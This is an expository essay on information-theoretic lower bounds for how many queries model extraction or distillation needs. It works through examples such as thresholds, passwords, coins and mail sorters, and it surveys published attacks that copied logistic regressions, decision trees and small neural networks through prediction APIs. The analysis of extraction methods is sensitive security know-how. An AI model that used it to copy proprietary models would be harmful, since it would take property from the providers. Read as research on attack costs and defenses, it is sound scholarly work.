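# Information-theoretic lower bounds on the queries needed to extract or distill a model

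## Copying a model from its answers, and how information is measured

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model when you can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Such a model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Companies often sell access to a model while keeping its parameters secret. A customer who collects enough inputs and outputs may be able to rebuild the function, or something close enough to compete with it.

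Each published attack shows how many questions one method needed to copy one model, and that number falls whenever somebody finds a better method. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver can learn from a message, can be used to derive a query bound, meaning a number of questions below which no method can succeed. Such a bound exists because a working copy requires a certain amount of information about the original, and each answer can supply only a limited amount.

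### Queries and answers

A copier sends queries to a hidden model and uses the answers to build a copy of it. A query is one input, and its answer is everything the copier receives for it. A copier may fix all its queries in advance or work adaptively, choosing each query based on the answers so far.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes several levels of detail in the answers of classifiers, the models that sort inputs into classes. The least detailed answer is a hard label, which is only the name of the chosen class. A service may add a confidence score for that class, or return scores for the k most likely classes or a probability for every class. It may also return the logits, the raw numbers that a network computes before a last step rescales them into probabilities. A full set of probabilities or logits is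 called soft labels.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends heavily on whether it returns probabilities or only labels, and logistic regression is the simplest example. This classifier multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). Anyone who sees p can recover the total, since log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that d + 1 random queries are, with high probability, enough to solve for the whole model. A hard label would give only the sign of w·x + β. For multiclass regressions and neural networks, their label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as their equation-solving attacks.

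A language model usually answers in text, which it writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A customer who receives only the text therefore gets a sequence of sampled hard labels. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that use only the model's inputs and outputs, including some with prompts designed to elicit a particular ability.

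Copiers also differ in what they know before the first query. One may know the architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect), and another may have data much like the original training data. The copier does not have to use queries to get this information. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much such data can help on SVHN, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. A copier who trained only on images that the hidden model had labelled reached 94.3% accuracy after 4,000 queries. A copier who also trained on the unlabelled images reached 95.8% after 250 queries.

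### What counts as a copy

Extraction, in the narrow sense, means recovering a model's parameters or its exact function, for example by solving d + 1 equations for the weights of a logistic regression. Distillation means training a second model, the student, on the answers of a first, the teacher, until the student's outputs resemble the teacher's, without solving for the teacher's parameters.

The literature does not distinguish consistently between extraction and distillation. Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one, and the person doing it normally owned both. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, count a distillation method as usable for theft if the student sees only the teacher's outputs and trains after the teacher is finished. The 2025 survey on language models defines traditional distillation by direct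 access to the teacher's parameters. By that definition, any copying done through a paid interface would be extraction. For counting queries, the useful distinction is between recovering a function and imitating it, because the two can require very different amounts of information.

Jagielski and colleagues ranked the possible aims of copying a model by how demanding they are. The least demanding is task accuracy, which requires the copy to give the right answer at least as often as the hidden model does. Fidelity requires the copy to agree with the hidden model even when that model is wrong, so if the hidden model takes a wolf for a dog, the copy must too. The usual measure of fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which both models choose the same class.

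It is hard to get that score to 100% by training alone. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on the same images of clothing used to train the hidden model, with labels supplied by the hidden model. The copies agreed with the hidden model on 93.4% of test images. Fixing every random choice in the training procedure, apart from small irregularities in the graphics chip's calculations, raised this only to 93.7%. On inputs of uniform random noise, agreement fell to between 59% and 66%. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the inputs it was measured on are also given.

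A copy is functionally equivalent to the hidden model if it returns the same output for every input x. Achieving this exactly can be impractical. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that output zero except on a tiny patch of the input space, and a copier who has not queried that patch cannot know what happens there. With pixels that take 256 values, a network only nine units wide can require on the order of 256³ queries, about 17 million. Checking equivalence is also hard in general. Even given both sets of weights, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it quickly in the worst case). In practice, researchers settle for agreement on nearly all inputs from a stated distribution.

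A harder goal is to recover the exact parameters, which is impossible from answers alone for common kinds of network. For example, the standard unit, a ReLU, outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and the constant going into it while halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behavior unchanged. So does swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections. A copier can therefore learn from inputs and outputs, at most, which family of indistinguishable networks the hidden model belongs to.

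### From spam filters to neural networks

An early paper, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), studied a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter with few changes and doesn't need a perfect copy of the filter to do so. The spammer can test messages but learns only whether each one gets through. The filter is linear, meaning that it adds up weights for the features of a message and compares the total with a threshold. Starting from one blocked and one accepted message, the spammer changes features one at a time until the filter's decision changes, which identifies a feature that matters. A binary search along that feature finds the threshold, and a similar search along every other feature finds its weight relative to the first. For continuous features, the number of queries per weight grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted. With yes-or-no features, such as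 whether a word is present, even finding out whether a feature matters can be intractable. Lowd and Meek ran their experiments on filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with more than 250,000 features.

By 2016 companies were selling predictions by the query. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at two of them, Amazon and BigML, and then extracted the models as an outsider would. Extracting a logistic regression for recognising digits from Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Of the four cases they reported, a decision tree at BigML needed the most queries, 4,013. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. The attacks needed so few queries because all the cloud services they investigated returned confidence values to many digits.

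Jagielski and colleagues then distinguished kinds of success that earlier papers had tended to conflate, and showed that a copier could recover a neural network with one hidden layer directly from high-precision logits. For a network of 12,500 parameters, this took about 150,000 (2^17.2) queries, or twelve per parameter, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. The ratio held for networks of up to 100,000 parameters. Oliynyk and colleagues later found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. They concluded that only a small fraction of the attacks on image classifiers can be compared with one another, because the copiers know different things and pursue different goals.

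### Measuring information in bits

The information gained from Lowd and Meek's binary search can be measured in bits, the unit used in the rest of the subject. If a yes-or-no answer halves the range of possible weights, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the copier gains one bit. Ten such answers shrink the range to 1/1,024 of its original length. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Shannon adopted the engineer Ralph Hartley's idea of measuring information by a logarithm, largely because it lets quantities be added. One two-position switch has 2 states and N switches have 2^N, so taking logarithms to base 2 gives 1 bit for one switch and N bits for N switches.

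Surprisal applies the same logarithm to a single answer. If a predictor gave probability q(y) to the answer y that was observed, the surprisal is −log₂ q(y). Suppose a mail sorter files each message as personal, newsletter or spam, and a predictor gives these answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. "Personal" then has a surprisal of 1 bit and "spam" has 2 bits. Under a predictor that gives each answer probability 1/3, every answer has a surprisal of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Surprisal therefore depends on both the answer and the predictor, so a surprisal figure is incomplete unless the predictor is specified.

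Entropy is the average surprisal when the predictor uses the true probabilities p:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are the true frequencies of the sorter's answers, the entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the penalty for predicting with q when the truth is p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

The uniform predictor needs 1.585 bits per answer where 1.5 would do, so its KL divergence is 0.085 bits. If the truth is uniform and the prediction is lopsided instead, the divergence is 0.082 bits, so the measure is not symmetric. In distillation, the loss that a student usually minimises when it trains on soft labels equals the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence from teacher to student, up to the base of the logarithm. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so reducing the loss reduces the divergence.

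None of these quantities yet says how much the copier learns about the hidden model. Mutual information does:

I(M; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | M)

Here M is the hidden model, which the copier is uncertain about, and H(Y | M) is the entropy that would remain in the answer for someone who knew the model completely. For example, suppose somebody holds either a fair coin or a two-headed one, with equal probability, and tosses it once. Heads comes up with probability 3/4, so the toss has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Someone who knew which coin it was would still face 1 bit of entropy with the fair coin and none with the two-headed one, or 0.5 bits on average. The toss therefore carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about which coin it is, and the other 0.5 bits come from the randomness of the toss itself.

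How much information the next toss gives depends on the earlier results. After tails, the coin must be fair, so further tosses give no information about which coin it is. After heads, the two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one, and another toss gives 0.317 bits, slightly more than the first did. The leak per answer is therefore defined as the mutual information between one answer and the hidden model, given what the copier already knows.

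Capacity is the largest possible leak per answer, over all queries the copier might send and all states of knowledge the copier might be in. For the coins it is 0.322 bits, which a toss reaches when the copier puts the chance of the two-headed coin at 60%. The capacity of a real model is often impossible to calculate, but an answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. That is 1.585 bits for one of three labels and 9.97 bits for one of a thousand. Shannon likewise counted 5 bits per symbol for a teletype with 32 symbols, and added that this is a maximum which the machine will not always reach. A telegraph engineer can choose a code that comes close to the maximum, but the copier can choose only the questions, and the hidden model was not designed to transmit its parameters.

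### The bound as a division

Put together, these pieces give the formula on which everything else turns:

number of queries ≥ (bits the copy needs) / (capacity, in bits per answer)

The proof needs some care, mainly to handle adaptive queries and copies that are allowed some error, but the coin example shows the character of the result. Identifying the coin with certainty takes 1 bit, and a toss carries at most 0.322 bits. Since 1/0.322 is about 3.1, nobody can be sure to identify the coin in fewer than four tosses. This bound is correct but too low to guarantee identification, because four heads in a row still leave a 1 in 17 chance that the coin is fair, and no run of heads, however long, brings that chance to zero.

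For a neural network, researchers dispute both numbers that go into the division, and the minimum for the same model can vary by orders of magnitude depending on whose figures one uses. At 32 bits per parameter, the network of 12,500 parameters occupies 400,000 bits, and an answer of ten 64-bit logits occupies 640. Dividing gives 625 queries, but the actual attack used about 150,000. Both sizes measure computer storage. Many of the 400,000 bits may make no difference to the function, and a copier who wants only task accuracy could need far fewer of them. Perhaps only a handful of the 640 bits in an answer give new information about the parameters.

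## How a count of bits becomes a minimum number of queries

Dividing the bits a copy needs by the bits an answer reveals gives a valid minimum if four premises hold:

1. The hidden model is one of K models, different enough that a good copy of one is not a good copy of another.
2. Naming the right one, with a chance of error of at most δ, takes at least (1 − δ) log₂ K − 1 bits.
3. The information from successive answers adds up, even if the copier bases each query on earlier answers.
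4. No answer leaks more than b bits.

For n queries, they give

n ≥ [(1 − δ) log₂ K − 1] / b

Somebody has to supply K and b, and a plausible wrong choice of b can make the result a hundred times too large.

### Why a list of models is enough

Premise 1 needs some justification because people don't choose neural networks from a numbered list. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) models extraction as a game. The copier knows which class of functions the hidden model belongs to, such as all linear classifiers with d features, and may send q queries. It wins if its copy comes within a stated error of the hidden model. An attack succeeds only if it wins with a stated probability against every function in the class.

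An attack that works against every model in the class also works against any K of them. Telling the copier beforehand that its target is one of those K cannot increase the number of queries it needs. A minimum number of queries for those K models is therefore a minimum for the whole class too.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* that choosing the list takes some skill. A longer list raises the minimum number of queries because the copier needs more bits. Models that behave alike also raise it because each answer is less informative. But if two models are too similar, one copy can be a good copy of both, so it no longer identifies the model it came from.

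### The bits in a correct guess

Suppose the copier names one model on the list of K candidates and is wrong with probability at most δ. Someone who hears the guess can identify the true model by first learning whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, choosing among the other K − 1 candidates takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits. On average, at most 1 + δ log₂ K bits of uncertainty therefore remain after the guess. There were log₂ K bits before it, so the guess must provide at least (1 − δ) log₂ K − 1 bits, a bound known as Fano's inequality. For about a million candidates (K = 2^20) and a 5% chance of error, the bound is 18 bits.

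The formula rounds in the copier's favour. At a 5% error rate, the reply to "is the guess right?" has an entropy of 0.286 bits. At an error rate of zero it has none, so a copier who must be certain needs all 20 bits. Rounding matters most for short lists. With two candidates the simple formula gives a negative number, but the unrounded version still works. Telling the fair coin from the two-headed one with a 10% chance of error takes 0.531 bits, or at least two tosses at 0.322 bits each. It actually takes three, because a copier who tosses twice and guesses "two-headed" if both land heads is still wrong one time in eight overall.

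The copier computes its guess from the queries and answers, and computation cannot add information about the hidden model. The queries and answers must therefore contain at least as many bits of information about the model as the guess does. Unlimited computing power would not lower this minimum, although limited computing power can greatly increase the number of queries needed in practice.

### Adding up the answers

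The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into one term per answer:

I(M; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(M; Y₁) + I(M; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(M; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the information that one answer leaks about the hidden model, averaged over the earlier answers the copier might have received. The queries need no terms of their own because the copier chooses each query using only the earlier answers and perhaps some independent randomness, so the query adds no information about the hidden model beyond those answers. If no term exceeds b, then n answers supply at most nb bits, and the formula follows.

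Adaptive querying resembles communication over a channel with feedback, where the sender sees what has arrived and adjusts the next signal. Scarlett and Cevher point out that, unlike the sender, who knows the message, the copier has to choose its queries without knowing the model.

### A threshold and a password

Suppose a hidden model answers "yes" to every number at or above some threshold and "no" to every number below it, with 2^20 possible thresholds. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so a copier who must always identify the threshold correctly needs at least 20 queries. Binary search takes exactly 20, so the bound is tight here.

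For yes-or-no answers, lecture notes from the University of Washington give another proof, which uses no information theory. Any fixed strategy forms a tree, with a query at each fork and a guess at the end of each branch. After 19 queries the tree has at most 2^19 ends, so at least half of the 2^20 models are never guessed.

Suppose the hidden model accepts only one string out of 2^20, like a login screen that accepts one password. K is still 2^20 and b is still 1 bit, so the formula still gives 20 queries. But the copier can only try strings one at a time, and in the worst case needs 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, guesses to be certain of the password. Angluin (1988) proved this in *Queries and Concept Learning* with an imaginary opponent who has not yet settled on a password. The opponent answers "no" as long as at least two strings remain possible. Every "no" is consistent with some password,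 and each guess removes at most one candidate.

The formula misses this because of the cap b. The first guess has one chance in 2^20 of hitting, and a hit reveals 20 bits. A miss reveals almost nothing, adding about 1.44/2^20 bits to the average. The first guess therefore leaks about 21.44/2^20, or 0.00002, bits on average. A guess leaks a whole bit only when two candidates remain, but b has to cover that case too.

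Adding up the actual chain-rule terms, instead of replacing each with the cap, gives a much stronger lower bound. The average for each guess includes cases where an earlier guess was already correct and nothing remains to learn, so no guess contributes more than the first. Collecting 20 bits then takes at least 20/21.44 × 2^20 guesses, which is 0.93 × 2^20, or about 978,000. Information theory therefore accounts for nearly all of the password's difficulty, provided that someone can calculate how much each guess leaks, which is easy for a password but usually infeasible for a neural network.

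The difficulty also depends on what the copier may ask. Twenty questions like "is the password in this half of the remaining list?" would find the password. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) quantifies this effect for a learner who can ask whether every example in a chosen region has a given label. Richer families of regions allow fewer questions. A prediction service normally answers about one input at a time. Jagielski and colleagues built networks that output zero everywhere except on a tiny patch, which a copier would have to find like a password. Counting these networks' parameters would not show how hard they are to copy.

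### What an instructor could show

Research on exact learning also uses measures that do not count bits. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) imagined an instructor who knows the hidden model and picks labelled inputs that rule out every other model in the class. The teaching dimension is the number of inputs the instructor needs for the model that is hardest to teach. It is also a lower bound on the queries a copier needs to identify that model with certainty, because the copier's queries and answers must also rule out every other model, and the instructor could have shown the same inputs.

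An instructor can teach a threshold with two inputs, the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", and a password with one, the password itself. But if the login screen might also be broken and reject everything, the instructor can teach the broken screen only by showing that all 2^20 strings fail, because any string left out might be the password.

A fourth case resembles the networks with a tiny patch. The hidden model answers "yes" inside some rectangle on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Goldman and Kearns' instructor shows six inputs: two opposite corners and one cell just outside each of the four sides. A copier without an instructor may face a rectangle of a single cell, and would then have to try cells one by one, as it would when guessing a password.

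| Hidden model | Bound from counting bits | Teaching dimension | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold among 2^20 positions | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Password among 2^20 strings | 20 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Password, or nothing accepted | 21 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Rectangle on a 1,024 × 1,024 grid | 39 | 6 | at least 1,048,575 |

Both measures are valid lower bounds, so the larger can always be used, but for the plain password and the rectangle even that is far too low. The teaching dimension is low there because the instructor already knows which inputs identify the model. One fix, suggested by Angluin's opponent, is to count the inputs needed to leave at most one candidate when every answer is "no", even though no model in the class would answer that way. For the password this count is 2^20 − 1, which is exactly the number of queries needed.

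### Copies that may differ a little

Most copiers want only an approximate copy. *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) derives the minimum number of queries needed to make one when the model being copied answers "yes" or "no". The distance between two models is the share of inputs, drawn from a known distribution, on which they disagree. For a tolerance ε, the covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest set of representatives such that every model in the class is within ε of at least one of them.

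The copier may ask any yes-or-no question about the hidden model. If it must always succeed and uses no randomness, the minimum number of questions is log₂ N(ε), rounded up. That many are enough because the copier can list the N(ε) representatives and halve the list with each question. With fewer questions, it would have fewer than N(ε) possible outputs, so some model in the class would not be close to any of them.

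If the copier may fail with probability δ, it still needs at least log₂[(1 − δ) N(2ε)] questions. The tolerance doubles because the proof needs a list of models that can be told apart, as in premise 1. Kulkarni and colleagues showed that a class always contains N(2ε) models at least 2ε apart, so no copy can be within ε of two of them.

Querying a two-class model for a hard label amounts to asking a yes-or-no question, so the minimum for yes-or-no questions also applies to anyone copying the model from those labels. The guarantee that this many questions are enough does not carry over, as the password example shows.

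When every answer is "yes" or "no", a copier that may fail half the time saves only one question, so with 2^20 distinguishable models it still needs 19. At the same error rate, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 9 bits. This bound is weaker because it also covers other kinds of answers. For example, a service's single answer might name the hidden model half the time and be blank otherwise. That answer carries 10 bits on average and lets the copier succeed about half the time.

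For answers of other kinds, Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for approximate copies. If one copy can be close enough to at most N_max of the K models on the list, then

n ≥ [(1 − δ) log₂(K / N_max) − 1] / b

How many queries a tolerance saves depends on the class. For the threshold with uniformly distributed inputs, a copy that may disagree on one input in 1,024 takes about nine or ten queries instead of 20, and each halving of the tolerance adds one more. For the password, two login screens with different passwords disagree on only two strings, so with any tolerance above two strings in 2^20, every member of the class is a good enough copy and the copier needs no queries.

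In other problems a tolerance barely helps. In group testing, a laboratory looks for a few infected people by testing pooled samples, each of which comes back positive if anyone in the pool is infected. If the laboratory needs to find only 90% of the infected people, Scarlett and Cevher's minimum number of tests falls by only about a tenth, as long as the laboratory doesn't identify many more people than are infected.

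For linear classifiers, the counting bound is close to the number of queries that real attacks need. Specifying d weights to precision ε takes roughly d log₂(1/ε) bits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe an algorithm that needs about 2d log(1/ε) hard-label queries, within a small factor of that bound. A learner who receives labels only for randomly drawn inputs needs on the order of d/ε labels. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiments, nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices was enough to extract most of the linear classifiers they tried.

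All these figures assume that the copier knows the distribution of inputs used to judge the copy. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that, without this knowledge, no fixed number of yes-or-no questions is enough for every distribution unless the class is finite.

### One answer with enough digits

A hidden model that returns a number creates the opposite difficulty, because a single answer may carry a lot of information. Suppose the model multiplies each of three inputs by its own secret weight, a whole number of at most two digits, and returns the exact sum. A copier sends the inputs 1, 100 and 10,000. If the weights are 37, 5 and 82, the answer is 820,537, and the copier can read the weights from its digits as 82, 05 and 37.

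The same trick works for ten weights of 16 bits each. With inputs of 1, 2^16, 2^32 and so on up to 2^144, the answer in binary is the ten weights written side by side. The copy requires 160 bits and one answer provides 160 bits, so the minimum is one query. This bound is correct but uninformative, because any copier needs at least one query.

The bound becomes useful again when each answer can carry only a limited number of bits. If the service returns 64 bits per answer, the minimum is three queries. If it accepts only inputs of 0 or 1, the total lies between 0 and 655,350, so an answer carries at most 19.3 bits and the copier needs at least nine queries. Ten are enough, because the copier can ask for one weight at a time.

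If the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the answers are exact, a copy needs infinitely many bits and each answer can carry infinitely many, so dividing one by the other is meaningless. Algebra still gives a minimum. In a model such as logistic regression, with d weights and a constant, each answer gives one equation, so fewer than d + 1 answers leave the function undetermined, however precise they are.

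### When early answers unlock later ones

The cap in premise 4 must hold at every stage of the attack, and a measurement taken at the start may not provide one.

Consider a service that stores a secret table of a million random bits at one of 1,024 addresses. The copier can query the service with an address and a position in the table. If the address is right, the service returns the secret bit at that position. If it is wrong, the service returns a new random bit each time, so the copier cannot tell from one answer whether the address was right. The copier can also ask for any one of the ten bits of the right address, but the reply is correct only 55.9% of the time.

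At the start of the attack, a request for a table cell leaks 1/1,024 of a bit, because the copier has only one chance in 1,024 of naming the right address. A request for an address bit leaks about 0.01 bits, the most that any available query can leak at that point. The address and table together contain 1,000,010 bits, so using 0.01 bits as the cap for every query would give a minimum of about 100 million queries.

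A copier can do the job with about 1.01 million queries, so the prediction was too high by a factor of about 100. The copier first asks for each of the ten address bits 1,000 times and takes the majority reply, which gives the whole address correctly more than 99.9% of the time. After those 10,000 queries, each table query reveals a full bit, and a million of them recover the table.

Scarlett and Cevher warn that a leak calculated for the original list of models can be too small once the copier's choice of query depends on earlier answers, because the models may no longer be equally likely, even if they were at the start. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) make this error in *Bits Leaked per Query* when they prove a minimum of log(1/ε) divided by the leak. They define the largest leak before any query and then apply it to every later answer.

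The smaller cap is valid for a copier that fixes all its queries in advance. The answers are then independent given the model, so their total information cannot exceed the sum of the leaks calculated at the start. Such a copier needs more than 100 million queries. To be sure of reading the right table, it would have to request all million cells at each of the 1,024 addresses, which takes about a billion queries.

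For an adaptive copier, b has to be the capacity, because the capacity covers every state of the copier's knowledge. Scarlett and Cevher give a way to bound the capacity without checking each state. For each query, their method takes any predictor of the answer and calculates the KL divergence from each possible model's answers to that predictor. The largest of these divergences is a valid cap on the leak, whatever the copier has learned so far. A poor predictor makes the cap higher than necessary, but the cap still holds.

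For the fair and two-headed coins, a good predictor gives heads a probability of 80%. The divergence is then 0.322 bits for either coin, which equals the capacity. For a cell of the secret table, a predictor that assigns probability one half to each bit value gives a cap of 1 bit. The minimum is then about a million queries, and the copier's 1.01 million is within about 1% of that.

A cap of this kind can also show that choosing queries adaptively helps little. If laboratory error independently reverses each pooled test's result 11% of the time, then no test gives more than half a bit of information, however much the laboratory already knows. Scarlett and Cevher's minimum number of tests for group testing is therefore the same whether the laboratory plans all its tests in advance or chooses each one after seeing the previous results.

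## Surprisal is not the same as information about the model

The query bound needs a value for b, the most that any answer can leak. Surprisal does not measure this leak, though it is convenient because both the provider and the copier can record it. The provider can log each answer's surprisal with little extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities. In distillation, the student also assigns a probability to each of the teacher's tokens before training on it, and the average of those surprisals is the loss that the copier watches during training. The provider's and the copier's figures can differ widely for the same answers.

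### Two parts of the copier's surprisal

Suppose the teacher gives an answer y with probability p(y), and the copier predicted it with probability q(y). The copier's surprisal splits into two terms:

−log₂ q(y) = −log₂ p(y) + log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

Averaged over the teacher's answers, the first term on the right is the teacher's entropy and the second is the KL divergence from teacher to copier:

average surprisal = H(p) + D(p‖q)

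*Theory as data compression* (2026) states the same result for data compression, where the KL divergence is the average extra code length from using a code designed for the wrong distribution.

The mail sorter described earlier labels messages as personal, newsletter or spam with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A copier who predicts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a surprisal of 1.32 bits when the answer is "personal" and 1.74 bits otherwise, or 1.53 bits on average. The sorter's entropy is 1.5 bits, so a copier with a perfect copy would still have 98% of that average surprisal, and only 0.03 bits come from the errors in the copier's predictions.

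The 0.03 bits measure the copier's distance from one particular teacher, but the leak also depends on which other teachers the copier thought possible. Suppose the copier knows that the sorter is either version A, with the probabilities above, or version B, with probabilities 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35, and considers them equally likely. The copier's best prediction is then the average of the two, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The KL divergence to this prediction is 0.029 bits from A and 0.031 bits from B, and the leak is the average of these, 0.030 bits. For any hidden model, the leak is the average KL divergence from the models the copier considers possible to the copier's best prediction, with each model weighted by its probability.

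### Surprisal as a cap on the leak

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) studied learners who choose which examples to have labelled. They calculated the information in an answer as mutual information, which is the entropy of the learner's prediction minus the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the model. For the two sorters, that is 1.571 − 1.541 = 0.030 bits.

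When the set of possible answers is finite, the subtracted entropy is never negative, so the leak cannot exceed the entropy of the copier's best prediction, which is the copier's average surprisal. Setting b to the largest value of that average gives a valid but often very weak query bound. For example, telling sorter A from sorter B with a 10% chance of error takes 0.531 bits. An answer with three possible values can have an average surprisal of up to 1.585 bits, so the surprisal bound is one query. Scarlett and Cevher's method caps the leak at the larger of the two KL divergences, 0.031 bits, which raises the bound to 18 queries. A simple test that counts how often "personal" comes up needs about 40 queries.

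A student's logged loss can't directly replace b, even as a loose upper bound, because it is an average over the prompts of one training run, while b has to hold for every query at every stage of the attack.

Surprisal is also a poor guide for choosing queries. A copier could choose the prompts whose answers are hardest to predict, which Houlsby and colleagues call maximum entropy sampling. They say that this suits problems where every measurement is equally noisy, but they cite toy demonstrations showing that in classification it can get stuck, repeatedly querying places where the labels are inherently random. A copier would make the same mistake by repeatedly asking a language model to roll a die. Each roll has a surprisal of 2.58 bits, but a copier who already knows that the six results are equally likely learns nothing from it. Houlsby and colleagues instead look for queries on which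 each candidate model is confident but the candidates disagree.

### When the answers are deterministic

If the hidden model always gives the same answer to the same query, someone who knew the model would have no uncertainty about the answer, so there is nothing to subtract from the surprisal. The information leaked then equals the average surprisal of the answer under the copier's best prediction. For example, each step of the binary search for a threshold has 1 bit of surprisal and gives 1 bit of information. The same equality applies to a language model when its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, is zero, because it then always picks the most probable token.

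The equality requires the best possible prediction, and a student trained by gradient descent may predict far less well. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained language models to imitate cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so a copier who knew that the hidden function applied one of them would need at most 8 bits to identify the rule.

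The models had to predict what random rows of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the loss quickly fell to its minimum, and under rule 54 it kept falling slowly. Under rule 30 the loss, and therefore the student's surprisal, didn't fall at all. But rule 30 is deterministic, and the answers could provide at most 8 bits of information about which of the 256 rules was in use. A copier who tried all of them would soon have found the right one and predicted every answer with no surprisal.

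Finzi and colleagues separate the two kinds of difficulty by limiting computing time. Among programs that can generate and score the data within the limit, they choose the one that minimizes the sum of the program's length and the data's average surprisal. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer with that much computing time can learn. The average surprisal under that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to the same observer, even if a deterministic process produced it.

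These measures can differ greatly from Shannon's for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long string of random-looking bits. If the generator turns a 256-bit key into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers with realistic computing time, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. A hidden model built on such a generator would have a lower bound of 256 one-bit answers. But a practical copier could predict later answers no better than the first, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the key.

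### What the provider can log

A provider can calculate the surprisal of each answer under the teacher's own probabilities. On average, this equals the entropy that would remain for someone who knew the hidden model completely, which is the quantity that Houlsby and colleagues subtract. It therefore doesn't limit how much a copier can learn about the model. At temperature zero, the teacher picks its token with certainty, so the provider calculates 0 bits for every answer. But a copier who considers 1,024 answers to a query equally plausible still learns 10 bits from the reply.

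Some providers might log the probabilities that the model computed before the temperature setting took effect. The surprisal would then be above zero, at 0.15 bits for a token with a probability of 0.9. It still wouldn't measure what the copier learns, because the copier receives the same token and learns the same amount from it whether the model gave it a probability of 0.9 or 0.3.

| Situation | Average surprisal under the teacher's probabilities | Average surprisal under the copier's best prediction | Leak per answer |
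|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll that the copier knows to be fair | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Label from sorter A or B | 1.54 bits | 1.57 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Deterministic label, 1,024 equally plausible classes | 0 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Deterministic label, copier already has an exact copy | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In every row, the leak is the copier's figure minus the teacher's. The provider knows only the teacher's figure. That figure is zero in both of the last two rows, although one copier gains 10 bits per answer and the other gains nothing. To calculate the leak, the provider would also need to know what the copier expected.

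The full entropy of the output counts as leakage if whoever picks the tokens deliberately encodes the weights in them, because the seemingly random choices then depend on the hidden model.

### Adding up the disagreement

Over a series of answers, the copier's KL divergences have a simple relation to the information leaked. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* (Haussler and Opper, 1996) describes this setting as a game. Nature picks a distribution from a known family, and a statistician predicts each of n independent observations from it before seeing that observation. The loss for each prediction is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the prediction.

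The payments add up to the KL divergence between the true distribution of the whole sequence and the one that the statistician's predictions imply. Averaged over Nature's possible choices, this total is smallest if the statistician always predicts with the weighted average of the distributions that remain possible. The smallest total is exactly the mutual information between Nature's choice and the observations. Any other way of predicting costs more. In the terms used for copying,

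average total of the KL divergences ≥ I(M; Y₁, …, Yₙ)

The independence assumption doesn't fit copying exactly, because each answer depends on a different query. But *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) notes that the same equality is known for supervised learning, where each label depends on an input. When the copier chooses queries adaptively, the chain rule gives the result one answer at a time.

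In the two-sorter example, a copier has only 1 bit to learn. The best predictor starts with 0.03 bits of excess surprisal per answer and incurs less as evidence accumulates, so its total is never more than 1 bit on average. A copier that keeps predicting 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 continues to incur 0.03 bits per answer. After 1,000 answers from sorter A, its total is about 29 bits, nearly all of it because the copier didn't update its predictions.

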